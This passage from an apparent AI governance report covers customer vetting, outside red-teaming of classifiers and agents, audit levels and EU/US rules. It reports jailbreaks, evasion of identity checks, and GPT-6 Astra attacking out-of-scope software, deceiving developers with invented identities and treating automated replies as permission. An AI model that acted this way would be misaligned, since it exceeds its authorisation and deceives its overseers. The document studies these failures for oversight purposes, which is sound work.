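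In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks as a sign of serious enforcement. The fine also shows that these checks can fail badly even at a bank with legal duties, trained staff and decades of practice.

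The comparison with AI is almost exact in one respect, because some of the same people are involved. Cheng found brokers who had arranged identity checks for cryptocurrency exchanges before they took orders for Claude. One said his team had done the same work for the exchange Bybit in the same village a year earlier.

The 0.2% figure applies less well to AI. It measures recovered money, not the crimes that customer checks deterred, which are hard to count. AI developers also have some advantages over banks. They can read the conversation, while a bank usually sees only names, amounts and dates, and they can restrict a dangerous capability to a few hundred customers instead of serving millions. But under a voluntary programme, they face no equivalent of the Treasury's fines for careless vetting. The banking evidence is therefore stronger against quick, automated checks of IDs and company registrations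 than against a small programme in which someone calls the applicant's clients.

Feldman and colleagues reply that anti-money-laundering rules were only meant to produce warnings for people to investigate, not to detect every case. They also point out that payment systems still work globally despite the checks. Both points are fair, but a single missed attacker with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe, whereas bank checks can do some good even if they miss most launderers.

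### What honest users pay

Identity checks create a store of sensitive data. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how providers can control the use of their models, notes that Anthropic's privacy policy covers ID documents and biometric data. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to check individual cyber users. Stored conversations add to the risk. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud platform has 60-day and 90-day retention tiers. A thief who obtained both identity data and these logs could link named people to their questions, and the victims could not change their faces as they would a stolen password.

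*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a zero-retention option for some business customers. The option protects a company's conversations, but not an individual's passport scan. Developers could reduce the risk of keeping passport scans by deleting the images after the check and storing only a code they could use to recognise the same document again.

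The people who lend their identities, such as the Indonesian recruits who were paid a dollar or two, may be harmed the most. Qian warns that brokers can reuse a person's face and ID to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving that person to deal with the police and creditors.

Access checks also exclude people because of their nationality or employment. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, an early analysis of OpenAI's check for organisations, predicted that developers would need photo ID from a permitted country. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies are based. In biology, Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen, and that independent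 researchers can find a sponsor. Requiring an institution is reasonable for the most dangerous tools, because testing their designs requires a laboratory anyway, but it is harder on a researcher in a poor country whose university isn't on the host's list of trusted institutions.

Broad exclusions also make misuse harder to detect. Most customers of transfer stations seem to be developers, students and academics who want a good model at a low price. Because they evade the restrictions too, attackers are harder to pick out, and a disguised connection is weak evidence of bad intent. If Anthropic served these people through verified accounts, the remaining evasion would be much more suspicious. Anthropic argues that allowing access would also help Chinese AI companies and, through them, the Chinese military and security services. Whether to keep the ban depends partly on whether it still slows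 those organisations down when so many people evade it.

Large companies tend to get access first. CBS News reported that the early users of Mythos Preview included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. A good argument for this order is that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Mozilla, for instance, used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. But those repairs don't protect a small hospital's custom software, and early access gives big firms a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one. Admitting more small firms would be fairer but would also increase the number of people who could leak the model.

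Private companies make most of these decisions, and their motives are mixed. Forrester expected OpenAI's reasons for its identity check to include tracing terrorists' requests, enforcing usage limits and preventing the theft of intellectual property. Anthropic's bans on distillation serve both national security and its own sales. Rejected applicants can't tell which motive decided their case. Government involvement doesn't necessarily make this clearer, since the United States has no public criteria for its "trusted partners". Written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the sales team would help. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification, which protects against persuasive impostors but leaves honest applicants with no one to appeal to.

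### Open-weight models and the value of a few months

Critics of access restrictions point out that filters and identity checks apply only to models that a developer hosts, not to open-weight ones, and better vetting can't change that. Some criminals already break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense, according to LB.ua.

The strength of the objection depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, UK AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Neither figure establishes the lag for biology, and a model can match another on average but trail it in the ability an attacker needs. Still, criminals must see some advantage in closed models, because they pay for stolen access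 to them even though open ones are free to download.

A few months can be valuable for cyber defence. *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies*, an article from a cryptocurrency news site, reports that an Anthropic security tool built on a public model had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That pace would allow about 12,000 patches in four months and about 21,000 in seven. But finding flaws is faster than fixing them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a single month, according to The Next Web. Software makers must then write and test the repairs, and customers must install them. Hospitals and factories are often slow to install repairs because they can't easily switch their equipment off.

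Four months helps defenders much less in biology. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and defenders would not know in advance which pathogen to prepare for. In four months they could update the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, but they could not build up vaccine stocks or factories. A restriction on biological capabilities therefore has to be justified mainly by the attackers it stops in the meantime.

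The delay also recurs with every new model. If open models stay four months behind, defenders who get each new model promptly keep a lead of about four months. In 2026, many defenders did not get access promptly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies in April, but freelance researchers could apply for its successor through Defense Access only from 6 October, six months later. UK AISI's estimate implies that an open model with comparable cyber skills could arrive between August and November, so some small defenders may have waited about as long as the attackers.

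Weak vetting can shorten the lag itself. Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time it would take to develop them independently. It observed MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and the number of fraudulent messages doesn't show how much they improved the rival models. If distillation does speed up those models considerably, catching fraudulent accounts also delays the arrival of dangerous abilities in open models. DeepSeek's new conditions for publishing weights could also lengthen the lag if the company applies them strictly.

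### Testing the vetting process

Developers red-team their filters before release, and they could test their vetting in a similar way. The tests below are proposals, though some have precedents.

A developer could test its access checks by hiring outsiders to submit false applications without telling the staff who review them. Some testers would use the identity of a consenting volunteer, and others would apply through a shell company with a website and invented client work. *Global Shell Games* shows that researchers can run such tests on a large scale. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that it had run one on licences to hold radioactive material, applying in the names of three fictitious companies, and that one had succeeded.

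If the developer rejects all of 60 false applications, it can be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that it would approve fewer than about 5% of similar impostors. The test should also include honest applicants, such as freelancers and researchers from poorer countries, because a process that rejects everyone would otherwise get a perfect score.

Another test would measure how quickly the developer can revoke access. A tester with an approved account sends agreed requests that imitate misuse, and the clock runs from the first request until every login and API key stops working. Timing from the first report of the problem would be misleading. By that measure, Anthropic contained the Mythos incident in 90 minutes, although Mythos had been exposed for about two weeks. The tester should then try to return under a new identity, because a ban achieves little if a new account takes an hour and costs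 $10. Clymer and colleagues' safety case already includes a team that measures how long it takes to return.

An outside auditor could also recheck a random sample of approvals by calling employers and clients. This would reveal careless decisions but would probably miss a rare impostor. If one approved user in 1,000 is an impostor, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. The auditor should therefore judge whether the evidence in each file justified the approval, and sample the most dangerous tiers more heavily. Rechecking a sample of rejections would show whom the process wrongly excludes.

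The contractor platforms suggest a simpler check. A developer could regularly send a harmless test request, which the filter is set to block, through every route into the model, including those for staff, vendors and testers, and confirm that the system blocks and records it. This requires a complete list of routes, which Anthropic evidently lacked, since its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers set out how they will verify their containment measures and show the findings in advance. For vetting, a developer would decide before the tests begin what share of impostors may be approved and how quickly access must be revoked, and would keep the restricted version closed to new applicants until the process meets both limits.

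## What does independent assessment add, and why repeat it?

During 2025, testers from UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, repeatedly attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In some of the same months, Anthropic's biology filters weren't running on the platforms its contractors used. The testers were measuring how hard the filter was to beat, so they could hardly have noticed. Checking whether it is switched on everywhere takes different evidence. "Independently tested" can refer to at least four tasks, and a developer can arrange for one without the others.

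### Four jobs and the access each one needs

| Job | Access needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the developer's tests | Nearly the same model, often with safeguards off; the exact prompts, settings and scoring rules | Dangers the original tests weren't designed to find |
| Run new tests | For capabilities, a model with safeguards off; for safeguards, the complete system, ideally with filter scores | Anything the testers don't think of or have no time for |
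| Judge the developer's methods | Test designs, scoring rules, statistics and the written safety argument | Mistakes in how the developer ran the tests |
| Verify the company's claims about itself | Logs, decision records, security arrangements and interviews with staff | Changes after the audit; well-hidden deception |

Repeating a test mainly catches errors in the original work. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeats often reveal faults in how a test was run or scored, or show that a model's results change with small differences in wording. A full repeat takes a lot of time and computing, so assessors usually recheck only a few results, such as surprising ones. A repeat is unlikely to match the original exactly, because a model's answers vary between runs.

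Independent assessors can run new tests that find problems the developer never looked for. They can use an ordinary customer interface to learn what customers can get from the system, as SecureBio did when it measured refusals on a safeguarded GPT-6 Astra. To find a filter's flaws quickly, they need more access, such as the ability to read the filter's score for each request. The score shows how close a blocked request came to passing, while a customer sees only that it was blocked.

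Judging the methods needs little or no access to the model and takes fewer resources than the other jobs. A biologist can read a set of questions about pathogens and decide whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. A security expert can ask whether a hacking exercise resembles a real attack or a puzzle.

Verifying a company's claims resembles a financial audit. The auditor might check whether the filters run on every route into the model, whether managers followed the company's own release rules, or who can copy the model's weights.

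*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the assessor sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal data, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and sometimes permission to train it further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development records. The scale works well for tests of a model but is less useful for the fourth job, where an hour with the engineer who maintains the filters may help the assessor more than a copy of the weights.

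### Find, repair, test again

Suppose a safeguard has 100 flaws, each round of testing finds half of those that remain, and the developer repairs everything the testers find. After one round 50 flaws remain, after two rounds 25, and after three rounds 12.5, or 12.5% of the original number. If each round finds a share *d* of the remaining flaws, the share left after *n* rounds is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

Now suppose 20 of the 100 flaws are of a kind the team will never find. Three rounds reduce the other 80 to 10, so 30 remain. More rounds by the same team can't bring the number below 20.

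A second team can find flaws that the first team can't see. After two rounds by the first team, 40 flaws remain, 20 that it can't see and 20 that it can. A third round by the same team would leave 30. If a team without that blind spot carries out the third round instead and finds half of all the flaws, 20 remain. But if the second team learned its methods in the same place as the first and misses the same 20 flaws, 30 remain.

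Faulty repairs have a similar effect. If one repair in five doesn't work, each round removes only 40% of the findable flaws, and 0.6³ = 21.6% of them are left after three rounds. With the blind spot as well, the total is 20 + 80 × 0.216, or about 37 flaws, about three times the result of the simple sum. A developer that never retests won't know that some repairs failed. In the version without a blind spot, its records after the first round would list 50 flaws as repaired, although ten of them could still be exploited.

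Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately also gives an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one team finds *A* flaws, the other finds *B*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is *A* × *B* / *m*. With 12 and 10 flaws and six in common, the estimate is 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. Both teams are likely to go for the same easy flaws and to share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low, but it is still more informative than the count of 16 alone.

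These calculations are all too optimistic for a classifier, because its flaws seldom have a definite fix. Even 12.5 flaws would be plenty for an attacker, who needs only one. Realistically, repeated testing can only make the search for the remaining flaws slower and easier to notice.

### The 2025 tests by CAISI and UK AISI

The fastest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access and then red-teamed the released version in July 2025. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

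CAISI at first believed that OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined them with a different kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had stopped at its first judgement, it would have reported the flaws as harmless. However, the public was already using the product when CAISI attacked it.

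UK AISI's work with OpenAI covered biological misuse and lasted much longer. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. UK AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with certain guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also exempted the testers from account bans and disabled individual safeguards on request so they could attack one part at a time.

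The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules or to train the classifiers further. Tests of the complete product were especially productive because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without moderation. Testing the classifier alone would have missed these faults, however strong the classifier was.

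Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. The two institutes tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both before and after release. They had access to unprotected, partly protected and fully protected models, live classifier scores, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed content policy. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

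Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its filters when it published its account. The account doesn't include the number of flaws or the repair times, so we can't compare the speed of the two companies' cycles.

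Anthropic later reported that further adversarial testing had found its classifiers still vulnerable to two broad categories of attack, and it then introduced the exchange classifier.

### Flaws found and risk reduced

These accounts show that outsiders found real faults and that the developers repaired them. It is harder to establish whether the risk of misuse fell, and by how much. A dozen reports could mean that the system was poor, or that the testers were good and had unusual access. OpenAI notes that real attackers couldn't see the monitors' reasoning and wouldn't be immune from bans, so some of the faults would have been much harder for them to find.

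The best evidence that the safeguards improved is that attacks took more effort. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Towards the end, a universal attack on the full system needed sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost their account. The testers knew the system better in August than in May, so weaker testing is unlikely to explain the extra difficulty. But they could still find universal attacks, and OpenAI doesn't report how many hours an attack took or how many flags it triggered, at either the beginning or the end.

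Everyone who has described this work had a stake in it. The companies published the details, NIST (which houses CAISI) credited the work with "concrete security improvements", and AISI welcomed the companies' posts. They may all be right, but a sceptic would want a measurement that could have shown that the work achieved little.

A simple test could measure how well repairs to the safeguards worked. After the last repair, the developer could give a fresh team the old and new versions of the safeguards, without saying which is which, and allow the same number of hours on each. If attacks on the new version take ten times as many hours and trigger ten times as many flags, the repairs have worked against that kind of attacker. The test wouldn't show how much harm the repairs prevented, because that also depends on the attackers.

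### An outside test that contradicted the developer's

UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows why, when a developer's results are reassuring, running new tests is more useful than repeating the developer's. In OpenAI's decoy tests, Astra never attacked the security infrastructure around it, so it looked better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Before the release, UK AISI tested for a different fault: whether the models would attack software outside the scope of their assignment. It ran them in a simulated network with their cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people then install) in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*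 notes that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

By this measure, Astra was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to do something it shouldn't. Greater skill could explain part of the gap, because a weaker model may attempt an attack and fail to complete it. But skill probably doesn't explain all of it, since UK AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity in general from Astra. For example, the model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

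One weakness of the set-up was that when Astra asked for permission, as it often did, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human employee might have read the reply the same way. UK AISI therefore rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and ran the test again. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

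The 29.2% does not measure how often a customer would see such an attack, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it, which UK AISI considers the main limitation. UK AISI concluded only that such behaviour is possible outside a simulation. Its scenarios drew on earlier incidents, so they have the same blind spot as the toy example. UK AISI says that finding kinds of failure nobody has seen before remains an open problem.

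The results appeared in late September, more than three weeks after Astra's release. After internal tests, OpenAI later dropped the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or report its work accurately. The outside test had concerned much the same fault, but OpenAI's own staff decided what to do about it.

### When an old result stops being true

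Even a perfect assessment covers only the version the assessors saw. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because jailbreaks and models keep changing. Findings about access controls and logging last longer, and those about who makes decisions in the company last longest. They estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an annual model test would be out of date for most of the year.

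In December 2026, UK AISI tested an OpenAI model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months building it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, but Astra did so in five hours.

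Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Anyone who had relied on Sol's result to judge GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong about the most important question, whether it could succeed at all. Once GPT-6.2 Astra was released, the earlier Astra result would have overstated the cost of an attack by a factor of 2.5.

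The test also had faults that counted against the developers, which shows that assessors need someone to judge their methods too. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. A router setup mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a better starting position than the institute had intended.

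Retesting everything after every change would be impossible, but the changes that call for retesting are fairly easy to list. A new model needs new capability tests and new attacks on its safeguards. A retrained filter or a different blocking threshold calls for repeating the attacks, including those the developer believes no longer work. A new way to access the model needs at least a check that the filters run there.

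### Assurance levels and the developers' alternative

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for making this work more uniform. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information, which they would use to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to judge the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

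Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit can prove. An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. They regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

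Auditors take less on trust at AAL-3 and still less at AAL-4, where verification is continuous and good enough to rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the safety of the AI, so auditors could conclude with high confidence after a thorough AAL-2 audit that a system is dangerous.

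The contractor platforms illustrate the difference between the first two levels. An AAL-1 audit of Claude could have truthfully reported that the filters were strong. An AAL-2 auditor, who also looks at internal use and security, would have been more likely to ask where else people could reach the model. Brundage and colleagues warn against this kind of error, drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of one part.

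They also want each finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. A filter's good result, for example, would expire on the day the developer retrained the filter. Software would run some checks continuously, others would follow a release or a serious incident, and slow-moving matters such as governance would be reviewed periodically.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment to the developer and would give assessors only the minimum information they need. A limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from the danger thresholds, but the Forum suggests independent methods for models near or past one. It also allows company staff to do some of the independent testing if they are sufficiently separate from the teams responsible.

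Some discretion is reasonable because few organisations can do this work well, technical standards don't exist yet, and every additional assessor adds to the risk of a leak. A fixed programme of tests could also waste scarce experts' time on models that pose little danger.

However, under the Forum's approach, the developer's own evaluation determines which models count as far from a threshold. If the developer wrongly puts a model in that group, few outsiders will examine it, even though their help would be most useful there. A sensible compromise would let the amount of testing vary but have an outsider confirm every claim that a model is below the threshold. The outsider would mostly read documents and repeat a few tests, so this wouldn't take many experts.

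Both proposals also serve their authors' interests. The Forum represents companies that would have to submit to audits. Brundage works at an institute devoted to AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain from more demand.

### Too little time, and who pays

Assessors' usual complaint is that they get too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the evaluation of Astra. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another evaluator, says outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

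Developers can reply that waiting 20 business days before each major release would be expensive, since that is about four weeks, or a quarter of the interval between releases. UK AISI's 2025 work suggests a way to shorten the wait. It wasn't tied to one launch, so the testers already knew the system when a new version arrived and could concentrate on what had changed. Testers still need time just before release, though. UK AISI had no chance to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, despite its long relationship with OpenAI.

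Payment is another problem, because a company that chooses and pays its assessor can choose a more lenient one next time. Working without a fee only partly solves this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees except free use of the companies' products. But it has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Government institutes don't depend on fees, but if testing is voluntary, they also need the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model.

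Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, a common fund paid for by all the developers could assign the assessors. The developer would still control much of the information, so assessors should be able to report publicly that a company refused access.

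### Control over what the public learns

Evaluators told NPR that no standard determines what their reports include. A developer's system card may mention an outside result with hardly any detail about how the assessor reached it. Readers then can't tell whether the assessor found nothing or found something the summary leaves out.

Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, for example, were better kept private until OpenAI had fixed them. But there is no security reason to hide how many days the assessor had, which version it tested, what access it asked for and didn't get, or whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion. SecureBio's disclosure shows that an assessor can publish some of this without helping an attacker.

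Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases regulators, with a shorter version for the public. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company and the assessors would do best to agree on these terms before testing starts, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

### Do the results predict anything?

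Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, expects tests to become less accurate as they move from single models to systems with many agents, because more things can vary. Models may also realise that they are being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

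UK AISI reads transcripts by hand to check whether models have raised their scores by cheating. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected in its published results, though this check can't rule out cheating that nobody recognised.

These criticisms count much more against clean results than against bad ones. When CAISI took over a computer session through ChatGPT Agent, it proved that the flaw existed, even if the test revealed little about other flaws. Four days of good behavior in a simulation support a weaker conclusion. Agreement between teams that use different methods strengthens it somewhat, and Mallen himself thinks the evidence is fairly strong that current models aren't gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Developers could also publish which post-release incidents earlier tests had predicted, so that assessors learn which tests are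 worth repeating.

### The risk that access creates

Developers worry that assessors will leak or lose what they receive. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, in a project supported by Google. They consulted 39 experts and rated each type of access against dangers such as theft of the model, tampering, jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

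Permission to change the model's internals ranked as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove its safety controls or plant a hidden fault that affects every later user. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Sending ordinary requests and seeing evaluation results ranked as the least dangerous overall, though requests can still help a competitor copy the model's abilities. Stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the work has ended, made every other danger worse.

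The report's precedents include LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in 2023 and that soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other examples don't involve outside evaluation. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that the ratings are only indicative. The ratings are a reasonable list of things to protect, but they can't be used to estimate how often assessors cause a breach.

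The recommended controls are mostly familiar from computer security: hardware login keys, access that expires automatically, staff screening, and secure environments from which nobody can export the weights. The developer should also give each assessor only the access that the task requires. This answers much of the objection, because the most useful access in 2025 was comparatively safe. The testers learned a lot from filter scores, internal policies and prototypes of the safeguards, and a thief who obtained these still wouldn't have the model. But they would help someone attack the filters, so they need protection until the developer has fixed the flaws.

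An evaluation can also cause damage when nobody steals anything. In July 2026, agents went beyond the intended limits of a UK AISI cyber test that ran with live internet access and the models' cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI reports 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system, and the institute began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Even with quick detection, an assessor who switches off a safeguard needs containment at least as strong as the developer's.

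### Evaluators inside the company

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced what NPR describes as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was also interested in such an arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia in a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge doesn't require the evaluator to be embedded in the company.

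Embedding evaluators within the company could solve several of the problems. An evaluator who is already there doesn't have to start from nothing four days before a launch. They can watch how staff use a model before its release, check that a repair has reached every system and ask the engineers why a test was cancelled. Much of this belongs to the fourth job, which evaluators do badly on short visits.

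Accenture was an odd choice for the first attempt because it also has a business partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. A finding that Claude isn't safe enough could cost another part of Accenture money. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases didn't address this conflict, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

Even evaluators without a commercial tie may start to see things as the staff do after months of working beside them. Internal auditors face the same pressure, and Gomez and colleagues write that auditors are usually protected by reporting directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Embedded evaluators would need the same arrangement and a right to publish, since a board can also want to keep findings quiet. Regular rotation would help, as would an occasional test by a separate team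 that has never worked alongside the staff. That team would know less about the system but would also be less likely to share its builders' blind spots.

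## Who can require these checks, and what do current rules demand?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that they can also limit the evaluators' access or skip the evaluations. A legal duty would remove some of that freedom. By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force requiring developers to assess their most powerful models, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. None of the three laws requires official approval before release.

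In the table, a check is "required" if a law demands it, or if a code that regulators use to judge compliance does. It is "encouraged" if a government recommends it or runs a voluntary scheme for it, and "absent" if the published rules don't mention it.

| Check before release | EU | US federal government | US states | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Required for models with systemic risk | Encouraged, for cyber abilities | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027, by a method the developer chooses | Encouraged |
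| Filter testing | Required under the Code of Practice if the developer relies on filters | Absent from the executive order and the accord; the federal testing centre attacks some filters by agreement | Required only indirectly: California and New York developers must explain how they judge their safeguards | Encouraged |
| KYC or staged access | Encouraged, as one possible safeguard | Encouraged, through early release to "trusted partners" | Absent | Encouraged |
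| Outside assessment | Required under the Code of Practice, with two exceptions | Encouraged | Annual audits required in Illinois from 2028; California and New York require disclosure of any outside role | Encouraged, through voluntary access for UK AISI |

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has this potential if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and then assess and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, although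 the Act exempts less powerful open models from some other requirements.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show regulators that it does so by other adequate means.

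The Act lets developers do all the testing themselves, but the Code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. A developer can skip this only if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

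The first exception has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's approach, because the developer's own judgement determines whether outsiders look at the model. The second may apply quite often, since few organisations can do this work well.

The Code requires safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and evaluations of how well they work. Its examples include input and output filters, refusal training and staged access. Staged access can mean limiting an API to vetted users, widening access as evidence comes in, or holding back the weights at first. A developer that relies on filters therefore has to test them, but it could choose other safeguards and never check a customer's identity.

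The developer must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is due by the day the model goes on the EU market, though in some cases the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. Regulators may therefore first see this explanation at launch.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer therefore risks a large fine if it neglects testing before release, but the Commission will usually act after the public has the model. That may be soon enough for a model on the developer's own servers, but it is too late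 for an open-weight model.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

No US federal statute requires any of the four checks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary process instead. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to help the partners better protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or prior approval.

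Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs. SecureBio had four working days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. But "up to 30" sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government three days would also be within the limit.

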